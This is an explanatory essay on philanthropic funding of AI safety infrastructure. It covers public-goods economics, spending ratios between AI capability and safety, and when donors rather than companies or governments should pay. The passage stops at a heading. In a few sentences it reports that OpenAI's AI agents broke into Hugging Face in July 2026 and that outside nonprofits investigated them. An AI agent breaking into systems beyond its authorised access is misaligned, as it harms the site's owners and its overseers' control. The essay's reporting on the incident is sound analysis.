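# Philanthropic Funding of AI Safety Infrastructure

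## What AI safety infrastructure is and why markets underpay for it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend far more on making it powerful than anyone spends on making it safe. Some safety work involves building tools and institutions that many companies, researchers and regulators could share. Customers for these are hard to find because the buyer would be paying for everyone else's use too, and many depend on donations.

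AI safety infrastructure means the shared tools, data, computing access and independent institutions that many parties use to find, measure or reduce harm from AI. It includes both the software that online platforms use today to catch abuse and research on risks from more advanced systems. It excludes safety work that a company does on its own products and does not share.

### The kinds of infrastructure

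One kind of AI safety infrastructure is software for testing models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes *Inspect*, which is free and open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code. A tester supplies a set of questions with target answers, a "solver" that puts each question to the model, and a "scorer" that grades the replies. The worked example in the documentation checks whether a model can infer that somebody holds a false belief. The institute also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with the program.

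People who run social networks, games and forums use tools to detect and review harmful content. The nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) maintains a rules engine that flags abuse as it happens and a console where moderators review difficult cases.

Incident databases collect reports of things that have gone wrong, much as aviation authorities keep records of accidents. The examples on the AI Incident Database's *About* page include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that caused an innocent person's arrest. Anyone may submit a report. The database held more than 1,200 incidents in late 2025, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's short guide *The AI Incident Database* (2025). Very few people do much of this work. The site's leaderboard credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with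 93.

Interpretability tools let researchers examine what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a free public website with data on 8.6 million artificial neurons from 10 models, where visitors can also change a model's output by adjusting its internals. Visitors do not need specialised chips, which few people outside the large companies have in quantity. That scarcity makes access to computing a kind of infrastructure too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offers free computing through its *Compute Cluster* for research on the safety of machine learning, much of which people outside industry could not otherwise attempt. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, gives researchers and students free remote access to the internals of large models, with money from the US National Science Foundation.

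Finally, independent evaluators test an AI company's models or examine its safety claims from outside the company. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

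Economists call a good non-rivalrous when one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and non-excludable when nobody can keep others from using it. A public good is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, is non-rivalrous but excludable.

The incident database fits the definition of a public good well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker *How is AI harming us?* sorts the database's raw reports by type of risk and severity of harm, and this reuse does not deplete the database. Computing time is an ordinary private good, because a chip running one researcher's experiment is unavailable to others and its owner can turn people away. Donors who buy it give it away in the hope that the findings will be public. Software falls somewhere in between. It costs almost nothing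 to copy, but a licence or a login can shut out people who have not paid, so a detection tool becomes a public good only if its owner publishes it.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Pollution is the usual harmful example, and a beekeeper's bees pollinating a neighbour's orchard is the usual beneficial one. AI has many harmful externalities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, gives the example of a system that produces fake intimate images of real people. The images harm the victims, but the cost of developing the product does not include that harm. The review also argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source.

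Safety tools also produce positive externalities, which creates a separate problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that a company bears the full cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the full benefit, and that each actor may hold back, expecting to benefit from what others pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI developers, suggests that exploratory safety research may be undersupplied because it has large spillovers and most of its cost comes at the start, before anyone knows who will benefit. The paper leaves open how much future safety research will be exploratory rather than incremental. Some safety work also makes a model more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for that work.

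Holding back in this way is free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that encourage it: each group member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, members probably lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do.

### Ten platforms and one tool

Suppose ten platforms of equal size have trouble with the same AI-generated scam. A shared detection tool would cost $2 million to build and would be worth $400,000 to each platform in saved moderator time and retained users. The standard test for a public good compares its cost with the total its users would be willing to pay. Here that total is $4 million, so the tool is well worth building.

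No platform will build the tool alone, because it would pay $2 million and gain only $400,000, even though the group as a whole would gain $4 million. The figures below assume that several platforms split the cost equally and let everyone use the tool.

| Platforms that pay | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | −$1,600,000 | $400,000 |
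| 4 | $500,000 | −$100,000 | $400,000 |
| 6 | $333,333 | $66,667 | $400,000 |
| 9 | $222,222 | $177,778 | $400,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 | (none left) |

All ten platforms are better off paying than having no tool, but each would do better still by staying out while the others build it. If nine have agreed and the tenth withdraws, each of the nine owes about $22,000 more and still comes out ahead by building. Every platform can work this out, and if enough of them act on it, the tool doesn't get built. No platform then gets a free ride, and an outsider sees only that a useful piece of software does not exist.

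The textbook argument is weaker than it looks for a group as small as ten. The economist Mancur Olson (2008) argued in *collective action*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, that small groups can often bargain to get the good they want because each member can see and respond to what the others do. The incentive to bargain shrinks as the group grows. Ten platforms could sign a contract under which none pays unless all do, so none would gain by withdrawing while the others kept to the terms. Four hundred small platforms that would each gain $10,000 have the same $4 million at stake but very little chance of negotiating an agreement.

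Experiments point the same way. Typically, students receive a sum of money and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions usually reach 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible level, fall when the game is repeated, and rise when the players can talk face to face. Students are a poor model of companies, which may be both more calculating and better at writing contracts. Still, the arithmetic of the ten platforms proves only that none will build alone, and whether they would build together depends on the particular platforms.

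Suppose one of the ten platforms is much larger than the rest, so the tool is worth $2.5 million to it and still $400,000 to each of the other nine. The large platform will build the tool by itself, for a net gain of $500,000. If it publishes the code, the other nine get a total of $3.6 million in value without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Blomquist and colleagues use his term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do, and apply it to states with advanced AI industries.

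But the large platform will build only what suits it. Support for more languages, for example, might cost another $300,000 and be worth $50,000 to each of the nine small platforms but nothing to the large one. The large platform would then have no reason to add it, even though the total benefit of $450,000 exceeds the cost.

The large platform also has no strong reason to publish the tool. It gets its $2.5 million whether or not anyone else has a copy. Publishing means writing documentation and answering questions, and it lets scammers study the code. If this costs the platform even $100,000, it is better off keeping the tool private. Publishing would also save its nine competitors money. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on public goods describes a close parallel, in which a shopping centre provides free parking and then loses customers to a new centre next door that can charge less because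 it has no car park to pay for. The large platform could sell licences instead, which would turn the tool into a club good, but a small platform may hesitate to run a rival's software on its own users' posts.

Something like this seems to have happened with online safety. *ROOST*, Mozilla's February 2025 announcement, described many startups, nonprofits and governments as lacking even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. By contrast, Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* describes the company's release of a library for tracing the steps inside a model, with an interactive version hosted by Neuronpedia. Anthropic may well benefit from what outsiders discover with this research tool, but a company would find it harder to give away a tool that mainly lowers its running costs.

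All these figures count only gains to platforms. The people whom the scammers would have robbed also gain, but they aren't part of any agreement among the platforms. Suppose the tool cost $5 million and was worth $4 million to the original ten platforms and $3 million to the public. The ten would not build it even if they cooperated perfectly, because they would lose $1 million. A good contract can stop the platforms from free-riding on each other, but the benefit to the public would still be an externality.

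### Two reasons for donated money

People who say that the market will not pay for a safety tool may mean that nobody can charge for it, or that companies would pay but nobody would trust results the companies had paid for. The two claims often appear together, but they call for different remedies.

The only problem with the detection tool is that it is hard to charge for. It checks scammers' posts and flags the same ones no matter who funds it, so money from the platforms does little to compromise it. ROOST's partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox.

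Evaluation, by contrast, has an obvious customer in the company whose model is tested, and some evaluators charge for it. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and accepts no other grants or investments from those companies, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses their models free of charge. It also declines gifts from employees of the leading ones, according to its *Why donate?* page. Since the market would pay for work that Apollo sells and METR declines to sell, the case for donations here depends on a judgement about conflicts of interest.

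The AI Incident Database has both problems, because it gives its data away and the companies whose failures it records would have a conflict of interest as sponsors. A funder who is unsure which problem a project has can ask what would happen if the companies offered to cover its whole cost. The donor behind the detection tool could then fund something else, but METR would have to turn the offer down.

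Both reasons have limits. Sometimes a good seems impossible to charge for only because nobody has yet found the right thing to charge for. Dues that shipowners paid in port often funded British lighthouses, although John Stuart Mill thought that no one would build lighthouses out of self-interest because passing ships cannot be made to pay. Free provision can also be the reason nobody charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a suggestion that when government supplies a good, private firms lose any reason to develop ways of charging for it. A donor who gives away detection software could likewise deter a firm that was about to sell some. Both reasons can also justify government funding, not only philanthropy. Mill concluded that government should pay for lighthouses, and taxpayers do fund Inspect and NDIF.

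### The vocabulary of giving

A foundation is an organisation that holds money for charitable purposes and usually gives it to others to spend. In the United States, a private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one person, family or company and faces stricter tax rules than other charities. A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose without asking for repayment or a share of ownership. For instance, Mozilla made a small seed grant for research at Columbia University that later became ROOST.

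A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which US law calls the sponsoring organisation. Once the donor has paid in, the IRS, the US tax authority, treats the charity as having legal control of the money, and the donor can only advise on how to invest it and where it goes. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* explains that the sponsor cannot be a private foundation, and that the donor receives a tax deduction in exchange for giving up ownership. The donor can therefore receive the deduction well before any working charity receives the money.

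A pooled fund combines money from several donors and distributes it through one grantmaking process. Donors give up choosing individual projects, but they also don't have to judge, for example, whether an interpretability website is any good. METR names the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden among its supporters. Neuronpedia had a year of funding from another pooled fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, when it shifted from crowdsourcing explanations of neurons to hosting tools for researchers, as its founders wrote in *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

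## How large the gap between capability and safety spending is

In 2025, companies put between about $540 and $2,640 into AI for every dollar that donors gave to make it safer. The range reflects different defensible choices about what to count, and none of the estimates include what AI companies spend on their own safety work.

Capability spending here means money spent on making AI systems more powerful or more widely available, including chips and data centres. Safety spending means money spent mainly on understanding or reducing harm from AI. Companies and donors don't track their spending by these categories, so each figure below is a proxy with its own definition.

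### Working out the ratio

Investment in AI companies is one stand-in for capability spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. The total combines private funding rounds, minority stakes, mergers and acquisitions, and public share offerings. Private investment accounts for $344.7 billion of it, including a $40 billion round for OpenAI.

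Another is capital spending, or spending on things a company will use for years, such as buildings and chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion this way in 2025, by a *Financial Times* count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). By the end of October 2026, their forecasts for the year totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

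The handiest source on donations is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors choose safety projects to support. The 2025 amounts in its table of 13 funders sum to $566 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The amounts Manifund expected for 2026 sum to $1.85 billion. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), which introduces a model of future giving to what Chuzeville calls "strict" AI safety, gives a much lower figure for 2025, $220 million.

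The rest is division.

| Capability figure | Safety figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025: $344.7 billion | Manifund, 2025: $0.566 billion | about 610 to 1 |
| All corporate investment, 2025: $581.7 billion | Manifund, 2025: $0.566 billion | about 1,030 to 1 |
| All corporate investment, 2025: $581.7 billion | Chuzeville, 2025: $0.22 billion | about 2,640 to 1 |
| Capital spending of four companies, 2025: $410 billion | Manifund, 2025: $0.566 billion | about 720 to 1 |
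| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 plans: $740 billion | Manifund, 2026 expected: $1.85 billion | about 400 to 1 |

The 2,640 figure deserves the least weight. Chuzeville's post does not explain where the $220 million comes from, and Coefficient alone has since said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. The $220 million could be right only under a definition that excludes much of what Coefficient funded.

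Between 2025 and 2026 the ratio of capital spending to expected giving falls from 720 to 400, because expected giving more than triples while capital spending grows by 80 per cent. The absolute gap still widens, from about $409 billion to about $738 billion. For every extra dollar donors expected to give, the four companies planned to spend roughly 257 extra dollars. The same figures can therefore be used to argue that safety is catching up, by quoting the ratio, or falling behind, by quoting the gap.

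### What the capability figures include

Adding investment and capital spending together can count the same dollar twice. For example, an AI company may use investors' money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which then spends it on chips.

Investment also only loosely measures spending on AI. Mergers and acquisitions make up $214 billion of Stanford HAI's total, and when one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, who may spend it on anything. Excluding these deals lowers the total to $367 billion and the ratio to about 650. A company that raises money in December will also spend most of it in later years. But the private investment figures understate funding in one respect, because they exclude government-backed money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

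Capital spending is closer to what people usually have in mind, but it also includes non-AI projects such as Amazon warehouses. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) puts the AI share at roughly 75 per cent for the same four companies plus Oracle. If that share holds for the four in both years, the ratios become about 540 to 1 for 2025 and 300 to 1 for 2026.

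AI data centres don't necessarily make AI more powerful, either. The research group Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the companies developing the most advanced models don't hold most of the world's AI computing power. Much of the computing power held by others presumably runs existing products. That counts as capability spending under the definition above because it makes AI more widely available, but a reader who worries only about increasingly powerful systems would want to exclude it. Research budgets are a better guide for that reader. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World. This is about five times what all 13 funders in Manifund's table expected to give in the whole year. Including other developers' research would widen the gap, though probably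 to a factor of tens rather than hundreds.

Even the totals are uncertain. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of the same four companies' 2025 capital spending as $359 billion, rather than $410 billion. The $51 billion difference is 90 times the total of Manifund's 2025 column. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth company, which raises the 2026 figure to as much as $828 billion and the ratio to about 450.

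None of these corrections changes the ratio's order of magnitude. The choice of safety figure matters more, because a difference of a few hundred million dollars can halve or double the ratio.

### What the donor figures include

Manifund says its numbers are often "best guesses based on public info". The most important guess is for Coefficient, which supplies $1 billion of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient has allocated that billion to catastrophic risks in general, which include engineered pandemics. Its $409 million for 2025 is similarly broad, combining $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Excluding the second fund raises the 2025 ratio from 720 to about 850.

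The next largest entry for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

If only half of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to AI and none of the OpenAI Foundation's money arrives in 2026, expected giving falls to $1.1 billion and the ratio for 2026 rises to about 670, not far below the 720 for 2025.

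The 2025 figure for Coefficient may also be too low, which would exaggerate the narrowing. It is a sum of grants in Coefficient's public database, whereas the 2026 figure is a budget, which includes grants that may never appear there. Manifund found that the database lacks a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July 2026, and another of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) tallies grants by funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. A commenter on it reported that Coefficient's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. If half were still missing from the $409 million, the real ratio for 2025 would have been about 420 and would hardly have changed in 2026. The missing share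 is probably smaller now, because Coefficient keeps adding back-dated grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its grants in detail, recommended $34 million in 2025 and $63 million in its main round of 2026. That 84 per cent rise is about the same as the rise in the companies' capital spending. Donors are almost certainly giving more, but the claim that their giving is growing faster than the companies' spending depends on Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, and on funders that were small or absent in 2025.

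Double counting is a minor problem. When one fund gives money to another, which then makes grants, both may report the same money. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants, or 0.3 per cent of the total, through Manifund, and each has its own row in the table. The overlaps in 2026 are larger. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with an expected $11 million in grants, gets much of its funding from Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which may also be counted in Coefficient's $1 billion. But even if $100 million of the 2026 total were counted twice, correcting for it would only raise the ratio from 400 to about 420.

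Removing duplicates properly requires matching individual grants, which can't be done with a table of yearly totals. *Historical EA funding data* did this by deleting Open Philanthropy's grants wherever they also appeared in the records of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

Manifund launched Trace, a database of individual grants, in August 2026. It held $2.8 billion in grants from more than 700 funders at launch, according to the launch post, *Announcing Trace* (2026), and $3.5 billion by 1 November. The dated grants go back to 2007, but the $3.5 billion total is less than the four companies plan to spend in two days of 2026.

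Trace collects most of its records automatically from funders' websites, so it misses grants that funders never publish unless somebody sends them in. Manifund fills some gaps in the data with rough estimates, which it marks. It also imported all of Coefficient's grants, including many for animal welfare, so anyone adding up safety spending has to filter by cause first. Trace itemises only 9 per cent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's money and estimates the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million. The figure in the bulletin, which comes from the same organisation as Trace, is $40 million, based on private communications.

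The ratio leaves out some safety money. Manifund omits the Future of Life Institute from its table, although the institute made $7 million in grants in 2025, and gives no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Government funding, like that behind Inspect and NDIF, is excluded because it isn't philanthropy, but a comparison of all capability spending with all safety spending would need to include it. The bulletin also follows funders concerned mostly with advanced AI, so it is a poor guide to donations for online safety tools like ROOST's. Much of the money it does count pays for training, career changes and policy work. Donations for AI safety infrastructure in the narrower sense must therefore total less than $566 million, but nobody seems to have worked out how much less.

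### Safety work inside AI companies

The biggest omission is AI companies' own spending on safety, which could easily exceed the donations. It includes both public research and work to protect the companies' own products.

Outsiders mostly estimate the gap between capability and safety spending by counting staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. She counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or 3.4 per cent, according to a summary on the website Mentat. OpenAI had around 200 and xAI two or three.

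Converting the number of safety staff into dollars requires an assumption about the cost per person. At $1 million a year for pay and computing, 373 people would add $0.37 billion to the donors' $0.566 billion, and the 2025 ratio of capital spending to safety spending would fall from 720 to about 440. At $5 million each, which may be realistic for a researcher who trains large models, it would fall to about 170. These costs are invented, and the staff count dates from early 2026, but they show how much the ratio depends on a number that the usual comparison omits. Alternatively, if safety received 3.4 per cent of Anthropic's research and development spending, that would be about $330 million in six months, more than half of what Manifund records for all donors in 2025.

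Anthropic's true share may be well above or below the average for four companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its first public sale of shares, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty does not determine how much the company spends on safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Companies have reason to sound ordinary to investors and cautious to regulators, so what they tell either group is of little use for estimating what they spend.

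Anyone estimating the gap would also have to decide how to count work that serves both capability and safety, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. Internal safety spending could be close to the wages of a few hundred people if none of that work's cost is counted as safety, and far larger if half of it is.

### Whether dollars are the right measure

Safety spending doesn't need to match capability spending. Capability spending is high partly because chips and power stations are expensive, while many kinds of safety work need people more than hardware. The dollar ratio shows how little donors spend by comparison, but not how much safety work is worth funding, which depends on what the next project would achieve.

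The gap is much smaller when measured in people rather than dollars. By Parmy Olson's numbers, the four companies have about 28 other employees for each full-time safety worker, and those others include sales staff and lawyers as well as people building models. Across the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time workers did technical safety research in 2025 and 500 did other safety work, such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Unlike spending figures, however, headcounts don't reflect differences in computing resources. Much of a capability researcher's output comes from the chips they can use, but a safety researcher with no access to a large model still counts as one person.

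Papers are a worse measure, because companies choose what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how the safety share of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has changed over time. It used a language model to judge from each publication's title how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. If a company ran 100 capability projects and published 10 of them, and ran 10 safety projects and published them all, half of its papers would be about safety but only an eleventh of its projects would be. The first version of the post also missed a number of safety publications, which readers then listed. The post warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two companies,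 because an index of papers is not equivalent to the front page of a company blog.

In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety, or at least one dollar for every two spent on other research. The target applies to research budgets and not to data centres, so the 720 to 1 ratio above doesn't measure how far companies are from meeting it. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be $3.2 billion, more than the 13 funders in Manifund's table expect to give all year.

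A fixed share is easy to understand and would grow automatically with capability research. But a company could get much of the way to a third by relabelling the training that makes its products reliable as safety work. It would also be difficult to spend such sums well. Anthropic's $3.2 billion would come to nearly $3 million per person for six months if it were used to employ the whole field of 1,100 people, and a company with that much to spend might hire researchers away from independent evaluators.

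OpenAI has made a similar but smaller promise, to put 20 per cent of its computing power into long-term safety research. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses company policies, points out that the promise does not define how to measure computing power, over what period it applies or how anyone would verify it. A one-third rule with the same gaps would be no easier to check. The two heads of OpenAI's team for long-term safety research resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

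## Deciding whether a tool needs philanthropic money

If somebody else was about to pay for a tool, a donor's grant changes who pays and little else. A donor therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. Four questions, asked in order, cover the likely alternatives:

1. Would customers pay for it?
2. Would an AI company or platform build it and share it?
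3. Would a government pay for it soon enough?
4. Would any of these payers make the result less trusted or less available?

A yes to any of the first three questions is a reason for donors not to fund the tool, unless the answer to the fourth rules out that payer.

The need for philanthropic money differs across three examples. WitnessAI sells software that lets businesses monitor the AI they use and enforce rules on it. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's free program for testing models. The third is an investigation by researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

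| Question | WitnessAI's software | Inspect | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would customers pay? | Yes, to protect their own business | Some might, but charging would shrink its use | OpenAI probably would |
| Would an AI company build and share it? | No need to ask | Perhaps, but to suit its own models | It could investigate itself |
| Would a government pay soon enough? | No need to ask | Yes, the UK already pays | Probably not in July 2026 |
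| Would the payer spoil the result? | Not for the buyer | Hardly, because anyone can check the code | Yes, if OpenAI pays |
| Does it need donations? | No | Not while the UK keeps paying | Yes, for now |

### Customers

Businesses will buy safety software that protects them from their own AI going wrong. The evidence is mostly indirect, because start-ups publish their funding more often than their revenue. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts about $626 million raised in 25 rounds in 2025, slightly more than the $566 million that Manifund's table shows for donors. It counts another $439 million in nine rounds by May 2026, including $58 million for WitnessAI.

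New Market Pitch sells research on this market, so it benefits if the market looks active. The nine funding rounds it lists for 2026 add up to its total, but that total depends on what counts as a safety company. A third of the money went to LMArena, best known for publicly ranking models by users' votes, which measures users' preferences more than safety. Without LMArena, the 2026 total falls to $289 million.

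A tool can have customers even when few start-ups sell it. Companies that sell only guardrails, meaning software that blocks harmful requests and replies, raised $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in the first five months of 2026. New Market Pitch attributes the decline to larger products that now include guardrails as a feature.

The answer to the first question can also change quickly. In the category that includes interpretability, New Market Pitch found no qualifying investment in 2024, about $100 million in 2025, and $150 million in early 2026, all of it for one company, Goodfire. A donor who decided in 2024 that nobody would invest in such tools had good grounds but should now ask again. Goodfire's funding doesn't make a free website like Neuronpedia redundant, though, because a company with investors to repay has reason to keep its best tools for paying customers,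 and many students and independent researchers could not afford them.

### AI companies

AI companies pay for safety work that others can use, but in small amounts. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It started a fund for independent research in October 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent that much on research and development every five hours.

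The fund paid for some useful shared tools, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to find out whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. Every developer needs to know this about its models and gains little by keeping the test to itself.

Demand for grants from the AI Safety Fund far exceeded supply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. The fund has named no grantees since, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects and has not announced a successor to the fund.

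In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that advanced AI runs on, committed computing valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, about five times the Forum's entire fund. The recipients include research groups led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed the pledge, saying it would help make future AI safe, according to Trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026).

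The pledge is for computing capacity rather than grants, and Nvidia had not settled which UK cloud companies would supply it or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Until it does, outsiders can't check the $250 million valuation. A company that values a gift at the price it charges customers reports a larger sum than the gift costs it. A university would still need other money to pay the researchers who use the computing. Nvidia also earns more when AI companies buy more chips, which would make it an awkward sponsor for research on whether to slow AI down. This conflict of interest is weaker for research on how agents fail.

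Companies also set terms that suit them. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Manifund notes that the awards can cover the time of experts from Mercor's platform, and that start-ups that sell AI training data, as Mercor does, cannot apply. Company money can still be useful. A researcher who needs computing for agent tests should probably approach Nvidia before a donor, and ask the donor to fund salaries.

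### Governments

A government can produce a tool quickly. The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and published Inspect, its testing program, the following May. The institute needed the program for its own work and giving away the code added little to the cost, so Inspect didn't need money from donors.

Tools that a government funds now may need philanthropic money later. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks that political support for the UK's safety institutions has weakened. Its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, for polling and publicity to defend them. If the campaign works, it will cost far less than replacing a government institute. The grant also means that private donors are paying to influence how a government spends public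 money, which some voters will dislike whatever they think of AI.

The same institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund found no published breakdown of who gave what. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether the fund could continue without the companies' money, and so can't say what another donation would add.

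In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays universities to study interpretability, robustness against attack, and AI control (ways to keep a system in check even if it misbehaves). DARPA says in *AI Forge* (2026) that many problems that matter for national security get little attention because they "lack immediate commercial applications", a reason close to the first of the four questions.

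AI Forge has been slower than Inspect. The White House called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A workshop with eight leading AI companies followed in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026), and the programme launched in June. In August its website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A team has to submit an abstract, win a place at a "Pitch Day", present its idea, and negotiate a contract. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million for 12 months, and the organisers expect a new round about every six months.

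Only US universities and military academies may lead an AI Forge project, so Redwood Research could not apply as the lead. The lead researcher must also be a citizen or permanent resident. On the other hand, AI Forge expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which many start-ups would refuse to do. A university team with an idea for an interpretability tool should therefore try AI Forge first, if it can wait, but a nonprofit may have to go to donors.

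### Berger's case for philanthropy

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor in the field, so he has a stake in the question. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), he argued to Ben Smith of Semafor that philanthropy suits AI safety because government will not "move as fast" and because "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. He added that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that people who learn the work at nonprofits could later join regulators.

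Redwood is his best evidence. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, eight months before the breach at Hugging Face, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When OpenAI needed outside investigators, a team with the right skills already existed. OpenAI could have paid for an investigation, but readers would have had less reason to believe a favourable result. The July breach also came before any regulator was due to have binding powers over the most advanced AI. According to Founders Pledge, the EU's AI Office was due to be the first, on 2 August 2026.

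Donors acted early in this case, but they do not always decide quickly. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. Schmidt Sciences, however, closed two calls for safety research in May 2026, with decisions due that summer, and Manifund could find no announced awards by 1 November. A large foundation with a formal call for proposals can be about as slow as a government. The advantage Berger describes comes from paying for expertise before officials have a reason to ask for it, and it shrinks as they start asking.

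His point about companies is sound but doesn't favour donors in particular, because a public inspector with enough staff would also spare companies from regulating themselves. The point about staff could even count against donor funding, if nonprofits with large grants outbid public institutes for the same few experts.

Berger made a broader argument in a July 2026 debate with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. The magazine Asterisk, which receives money from Coefficient, published it as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger said that governments and markets both neglect some people, such as those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine but don't vote in US elections and can't pay enough to interest drug companies. The argument only partly fits AI safety. People in poor countries and future generations have no say over American AI companies, but many of the people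 at risk are American voters. Government has a reason to protect those voters, so the case for donations on their behalf rests on government acting late.

### Whether donors let governments off

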